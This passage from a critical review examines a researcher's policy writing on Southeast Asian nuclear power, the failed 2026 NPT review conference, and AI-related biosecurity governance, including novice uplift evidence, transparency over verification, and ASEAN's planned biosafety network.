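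None of the four articles gives a test for when a regulator is ready. Without one, a government can agree with every condition and still keep to its construction date. According to the introduction to the CSIS collection, proposals like Trajano's are not new, and political hesitation and institutional inertia have held them back.

### Cost, liability and suppliers

Critics of the region's nuclear plans doubt that SMRs will be affordable. In *Can Small Modular Reactors Make Nuclear Work in Southeast Asia?*, Daiss (2026) questioned whether the enthusiasm was commercially realistic. He noted that governments in the region had turned to nuclear power before when fuel prices or demand jumped, then retreated when construction costs rose, financing disappeared or the public objected. The 2026 oil shock fits the first half of that pattern. Trajano's answer on cost is the concession in his Lowy article,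 together with new sources of loans, which make a plant easier to start but do not make its electricity cheaper than the alternatives. The World Bank dropped its ban on nuclear lending in June 2025, and the Asian Development Bank has also changed its policy.

In November 2026, Gabrielle See reported two further problems, liability and natural disasters, in *Southeast Asia's bet on small nuclear reactors fuels big energy security risks*, an article for the website Green Central Banking that the anti-nuclear site nuclear-news reposted. The law firm Stephenson Harwood warned that without a framework for cross-border claims, people harmed by an accident in a neighbouring country might have no legal recourse, however good that country's safety standards were. Trajano had called for such frameworks in April, but only in a clause, and he did not say which treaty or compensation fund he preferred.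 Dinita Setyawati of Ember said that existing SMR designs do not fully account for the region's exposure to natural disasters or climate change. Trajano did not discuss earthquakes, typhoons or floods at reactor sites in any of the four articles.

Dependence on suppliers is a harder objection for Trajano to answer, because he argues that nuclear power improves security by reducing dependence. In Fortune he described it as domestically controlled, at least compared with imported fossil fuels. But a country that buys a reactor usually needs the seller's technology and fuel, and often its loans. The IEA's *Southeast Asia's energy challenges and emerging opportunities* warns that these arrangements can last for decades, and an Eco-Business opinion article, *Asean's nuclear choices, geopolitical consequences*, adds that they tie buyers to the supplier's government. Trajano replied that uranium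 comes from a more diverse market than oil and gas. That helps with ordinary reactors, but not with the advanced SMRs that depend on Russian fuel. His warning about "paper regulators" covers reliance on vendors for expertise, but he said much less about relying on them for fuel and finance, although Vietnam's agreement with Russia makes this a practical question.

### The failed treaty review of 2026

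The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain with three parts. Five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their nuclear weapons for now but must pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members normally meet every five years to review progress and try to agree on a final document. This requires consensus, so a single government can block it.

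The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without agreement. In a 3 June commentary, *The 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (Trajano, 2026), Trajano noted that it was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022. He blamed disputes over disarmament, regional proliferation and wider rivalry between the major powers.

He gave two reasons why the failure matters to Southeast Asia. The region's countries have renounced nuclear weapons and rely on the treaty to restrain those that have them. Several also want reactors, so they need technical help and international safeguards that other countries trust. The treaty remains in force and inspections continue despite the failure. His claim that repeated failure weakens confidence in the system is plausible, but he did not identify any safeguard or aid programme that the region lost in May.

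The commentary is more persuasive on attacks against nuclear plants. ASEAN's members had jointly raised the danger of military action around nuclear facilities, and Trajano argued that Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines must now plan for armed attack, sabotage and cyber disruption as well as accidents. He recommended more investment in regulators, safeguards, physical protection and emergency preparation, and closer regional coordination in a crisis. Governments can do this without waiting for another conference. However, guards and fences are little use against a missile, and he did not say whether the risk of war should affect whether or where a country builds a reactor.

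Trajano supported ASEAN's position that the nuclear powers must do their part on disarmament if other countries are to keep their own commitments. The Philippines, speaking for ASEAN as its chair, asked the nuclear powers to adopt a no-first-use policy and to give legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. ASEAN also wants them to sign and ratify, without reservations, the protocol to the 1995 Treaty of Bangkok, which made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. They have delayed doing so for decades, and Trajano suggested no new way to persuade them.

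## Policy reports on artificial intelligence and biological security

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, but unlike the nuclear treaty, which has inspectors, it has no formal system for verifying that its members comply. Trajano writes about how Southeast Asia could reduce biological risks without such a system, and about how AI changes those risks. He co-wrote all the works discussed here. His most regular co-authors are Jeselyn, a research analyst at the NTS Centre who publishes under a single name, and Caballero-Anthony.

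### How AI entered the work

The three first wrote about biotechnology in general. Their commentary *Advances in Biotechnology*, which RSIS published in December 2023, mentions AI only once, as another important technology. They argued that gene editing and synthetic biology, which builds or redesigns living things, were getting cheaper and spreading faster than governments could regulate them. They wanted a permanent regional association of biosafety and biosecurity experts. ASEAN's leaders called for a roughly similar network ten months later, though there is no evidence that the commentary influenced them.

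*Cyberbiosecurity* (Jeselyn and Trajano, October 2024) is about protecting biological data, laboratory equipment and facilities from digital attack or misuse. Laboratories increasingly keep genetic data in the cloud and run equipment over networks, so an intruder could steal research or halt work. Jeselyn and Trajano expected AI to make such attacks more common. They found that governments in the region handled cybersecurity and biosecurity separately, and they wanted specialists in both fields to write joint standards. They based their case on the vulnerability of laboratories and gave no example of an attack on one in Southeast Asia.

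Trajano's nuclear work shaped a January 2025 commentary for RSIS, *Biosecurity Awareness and Education in Southeast Asia*. He and Jeselyn proposed that universities and think tanks train laboratory staff in security, as nuclear education networks already did for the nuclear industry, and that ASEAN members set up regional centres of excellence.

Trajano also co-wrote larger studies. RSIS's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in Southeast Asia* (2024), by Caballero-Anthony, Trajano, Jose Ma. Luis Montesclaros and Jeselyn, recommended a regional framework for securing the supply chain of dangerous pathogens and toxins, among other measures. Caballero-Anthony, Trajano and colleagues published a longer study under the same title in March 2026. The Asia Centre for Health Security, where Caballero-Anthony leads work on biosecurity, collaborated on the 2024 report and funded a related journal article.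 Its support is probably one reason Trajano's output shifted towards biology.

### Oversight of dual-use research

That article, Caballero-Anthony, Montesclaros and colleagues (2025), *DURC Landscape in Southeast Asia*, appeared in the journal *Applied Biosafety*, with Trajano as the last of four authors. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research that is meant to do good but whose results could easily be misused to cause harm. The authors wanted to know how seriously Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand took DURC.

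They first searched the countries' BWC statements and reports for references to such research. Then they reviewed laws and policies and interviewed 32 experts between March and September 2024. Singapore and Thailand had binding laws, official lists of dangerous agents, mandatory review committees in research institutions, and agencies to oversee them. However, Thailand's law covered DURC only by implication. The other three countries had guidelines, draft lists and voluntary committees, but no dedicated agency. Only about 30% of Malaysia's public universities had a committee, and the country's bill to implement the BWC had been stuck since 2015.

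Interviewees said that researchers often failed to recognise dual-use research of concern (DURC) in their own projects, even in Singapore and Thailand. Experts rated the risk from DURC as high in Indonesia, which had few safeguards, and low in Singapore, which had the most. The authors pointed out that a low rating could reflect confidence in existing rules.

The interviews and legal comparison are more informative than the search of statements, whose criteria were so loose that almost any government would meet them. Caballero-Anthony and colleagues counted a Philippine reference to a national action plan as an indirect mention of DURC, and credited Malaysia for a joint ASEAN statement about peaceful uses of technology. Their main recommendation was that every country in the region should make institutional committees mandatory, train committee members to a common standard and create a national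 body to coordinate the committees.

### The argument about AI

AI became the main subject in May 2025 with *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (Trajano and Jeselyn, 2025), which described it as both useful and dangerous. Singapore's National Environment Agency already used it to anticipate dengue outbreaks, and laboratories could use it to control access or to weigh a study's risks before approving it. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data and used to help design proteins or other biological parts, could speed up work on medicines and vaccines.

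The two authors warned that the same tools made advanced bioengineering accessible to people with little scientific training. They did not clearly distinguish chatbots, which can explain a procedure to a beginner, from design tools, which usually need a user who understands their output. Jonas Sandbrink had separated the two risks in a 2023 paper. Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony cited that paper in their December 2025 policy report for RSIS, *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence*, and gave language models a larger part in the argument. They also noted that a language model might operate specialist biological models for a user, which would make the distinction matter less.

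The August commentary *Strengthening Transparency at the AI-Biotech Nexus* (Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony, 2025) was mainly about oversight. Its authors wrote that private AI laboratories, start-ups and universities were doing powerful research outside government control. They gave the example of cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments for customers who may never visit. They also asked how much responsibility AI developers should bear compared with the scientists who use their models.

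They repeated the question in December and again did not answer it. It is hard to answer because a developer can test and restrict a model before release but cannot see what happens in a laboratory, while a scientist controls the experiment but may know little about the model's hazards. Still, a government needs at least a provisional answer to decide whom to license or hold liable.

### What the risk claims rest on

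The December report synthesizes other people's work and contains no new experiments or interviews. It includes a table of AI tools that scientists could use for beneficial or harmful purposes. Some of the harms the report describes are much better supported than others.

| Tool | Harm suggested | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weapons aimed at people with particular genetic traits | Speculation |
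| AI tools for CRISPR gene editing | Harmful pathogens or organisms | Speculation from the technology's general dual use |
| Moremi Bio, an AI agent for drug discovery | A protein more toxic than the nerve agent sarin | Computer prediction |
| Language models trained on biological literature | Guidance that lowers barriers to misuse | Expert argument and developers' tests |
| RoseTTAFold and ProGen, which model or design proteins | Proteins suited to use in weapons | Experiments for the useful abilities, speculation for the harm |

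One footnote lists seven sources for the whole table, which makes it difficult to match each claim to its evidence. The Moremi claim comes from a 2025 preprint by Gertrude Hattoh and colleagues, who used software to estimate how toxic the agent's designs would be. These estimates do not show that the proteins would work as predicted in a living body. The AlphaFold claim is weaker, because predicting a protein's shape is far from making a weapon that targets people by their genes. The table presents these claims side by side, which makes the least plausible harm look as well supported as the most plausible one.

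The reports' central concern was novice uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person with little training to carry out dangerous biological work. To measure it, researchers would have to give AI to one group of beginners, give a similar group only ordinary sources such as the internet, and see how much better the first group did. Practical tasks matter most, since someone who can answer questions about a procedure may still fail to carry it out in a laboratory. The December report cites no trial of this kind. It relies on a World Economic Forum risk report, a paper by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues about the capabilities of biological AI models, an article on OpenAI's safeguards and a warning from OpenAI.

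OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its future models would probably reach a "High" level of biological capability, at which people with basic training might get meaningful help in creating biological threats. A developer can test its models more thoroughly than most outsiders can, but this warning was a forecast, and it was out of date by December because OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent in July under the safeguards meant for that level, as a precaution. In August, Trajano and colleagues wrote that evaluations by OpenAI and others "indicate" that AI may soon help novices reproduce known threats. In December they made the claim more strongly, writing that evaluations "show" this without saying whose evaluations they were, although the evidence had hardly changed.

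The language models they named, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were released in 2023 and 2024. Findings about them are weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a model released in 2026. The report gives policymakers good reason to take novice uplift seriously, but they can't use it to estimate how large that uplift is.

### AI as a defence

The authors also wanted governments to use AI against biological threats in ways that go well beyond disease surveillance. Drawing on a January 2025 RAND report by David Luckey and colleagues, they proposed using AI to trace networks that buy dual-use biological materials illegally, analyse satellite images for signs of weapons work, and map terrorist groups from their social media activity and travel. They said AI could also look for distinctive features in a biological sample to help investigators work out where the material came from and who was responsible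 for an attack.

Disease surveillance has the best support, since Singapore already uses AI for dengue. The authors described the other uses as possibilities and gave no trial results. Satellite analysis looks especially doubtful, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may look alike from above. Trajano and Jeselyn had written in May that deliberate misuse was hard to detect reliably because the technology is dual-use. Mapping people's travel and online activity would also affect many who have done nothing wrong, yet the report does not discuss privacy.

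A mistaken attribution could lead one government to accuse another of breaking the BWC. To reduce this risk, the authors wanted ASEAN to agree on principles of accountability, auditability and traceability for the AI systems involved. Governments would disclose the sources, methods and limits of their tools so that others could judge a finding before acting on it. This is one of their most useful proposals, although it may be hard to follow when the software is proprietary or the data is secret.

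### Transparency over verification

In August and again in December, the authors recommended "transparency over verification". Verification means that an independent party checks what a government says, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material. Under a transparency arrangement, governments volunteer information and others decide whether to believe it. The authors did not claim that transparency was better, but they considered formal verification of the BWC out of reach and thought that ASEAN, with its long practice of dialogue and confidence-building, could manage the more modest option.

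In August they proposed a voluntary regional reporting mechanism through which governments would share their policies on AI and biosecurity, oversight frameworks and ethical guidelines. It would be cheap and might show which countries had no rules. But policy documents contain little information about what private laboratories are doing, and a country without a policy would have almost nothing to report.

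The BWC's existing voluntary system gives some idea of how the new one might work. Every year, treaty members are supposed to submit forms about their laboratories, disease outbreaks, laws and past weapons programmes. RSIS's *Advancing BWC Confidence-Building Measures in Southeast Asia* (2025), by the same three authors and based mostly on a September workshop with 25 experts, found that every ASEAN country in the treaty had submitted at least one report, but nearly half struggled to meet the annual deadline and Indonesia had sent nothing since 2015. The United Nations unit that receives the forms has no mandate to analyse them or point out discrepancies.

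The clearest benefits of reporting were domestic. Cambodia began its reports in 2022 with six government agencies and had 12 working together within two years. RSIS also records that the Philippines trained officials in Laos, who then submitted their country's first report. These examples suggest that reporting can make ministries cooperate and expose gaps in the law. They are much weaker evidence that it reassures other countries, and the authors acknowledged that late or incomplete reports can reduce trust.

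The August commentary and the December report on AI each make five recommendations, four of them nearly identical. Both call for the use of existing and planned ASEAN bodies, common principles for AI, more training and technical help for governments, and a larger role for scientists, ethicists and civil society. The December report drops the commentary's proposal for a mechanism through which governments would report, and adds industry self-regulation. The authors did not explain the change, but they still supported transparency. Their report on the BWC forms, published the same month, explores new reporting-style mechanisms for the region.

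### Whether self-regulation closes the gap

Under self-regulation, scientists and companies adopt guidelines voluntarily. The authors accepted it because, without tight government oversight, it was already the default. Trajano and Jeselyn had made the same observation in May, when they also suggested regional AI-bioethics committees and joint monitoring, neither of which is among the later recommendations.

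There is a reasonable case for voluntary codes as a temporary measure. Scientists can revise a code quickly and often understand new research better than officials do, while biosecurity bills in Indonesia and Malaysia have been pending for a decade. The December report's example is Singapore's code of conduct for life-science professionals, which promotes a culture of responsibility. But that code supplements a law that requires laboratories to have biosafety committees and assess risks, so a code would have to do much more in a country without such a law.

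Self-regulation does not close the oversight gap that the authors identified, because a voluntary code leaves the private organisations they were worried about outside government control. The organisations most likely to sign are probably the careful ones, and a professional guideline will not deter a person planning an attack. Singapore's code also addresses life scientists, so it leaves open what AI model developers should do.

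The authors' own research also weighs against relying on voluntary measures. In the *Applied Biosafety* article, Caballero-Anthony and colleagues found that Malaysia's reliance on voluntary compliance and its weak institutions hindered timely action on risky research, so they wanted mandatory committees. *The dual use of research ethics committees* likewise argues that professional self-governance is not enough to preserve biosecurity. Trajano has been stricter about nuclear power, for which he wants independent regulators in place before construction begins, and he has not explained why AI-assisted biology should need less oversight.

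In *Biotechnology*, a fact sheet that repeats the December recommendations, Jeselyn (2026) wrote that self-regulation "will be the default approach". The earlier report had said only that it "has been". A stronger proposal would combine voluntary codes with the mandatory committees the authors already recommended, and set a date for governments to review whether companies comply.

### The planned ASEAN network

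Many of these proposals depend on the ASEAN Biosafety and Biosecurity Network. In a declaration that October, ASEAN leaders committed to strengthening biosafety and biosecurity, called for the network, and assigned health ministers to work with other ministries (ASEAN, 2024). Trajano and his co-authors hoped the network would host discussions on AI and, in the August version, the voluntary reports.

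Progress has been slow. Officials agreed on the network's terms of reference in Kuala Lumpur in July 2025, according to the Vientiane Times. Xinhua's *ASEAN moves to strengthen regional biosafety, biosecurity* (2025) reported that they met again in Laos that September to work on a plan of action for the declaration. In her May 2026 fact sheet, Jeselyn still called the network "soon-to-be established". A month later, in *Beyond Pandemic Preparedness* (2026), she urged ASEAN to put it into operation. She also noted that ASEAN's long-term social and cultural plan, adopted in May 2025, did not mention it. The network was therefore not yet working in June 2026, and it is unclear whether it has started since.

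On 12 June 2026, Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony presented their reports at a conference in Kuala Lumpur. RSIS's *The Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in Southeast Asia* (2026) records that representatives of the ASEAN Secretariat's health division received the reports well, but does not mention any commitment to adopt their proposals.

The network's design may not suit its proposed role. Wilton Park's *Regional coordination and network development*, an account of a policy dialogue, describes a network that health officials would lead at first, with defence and foreign affairs officials taking part. Officials from animal health, law enforcement, agriculture and environmental health could join later. The account does not list technology ministries or AI companies among these groups, so ASEAN would probably have to bring them in before the network could do much about AI.
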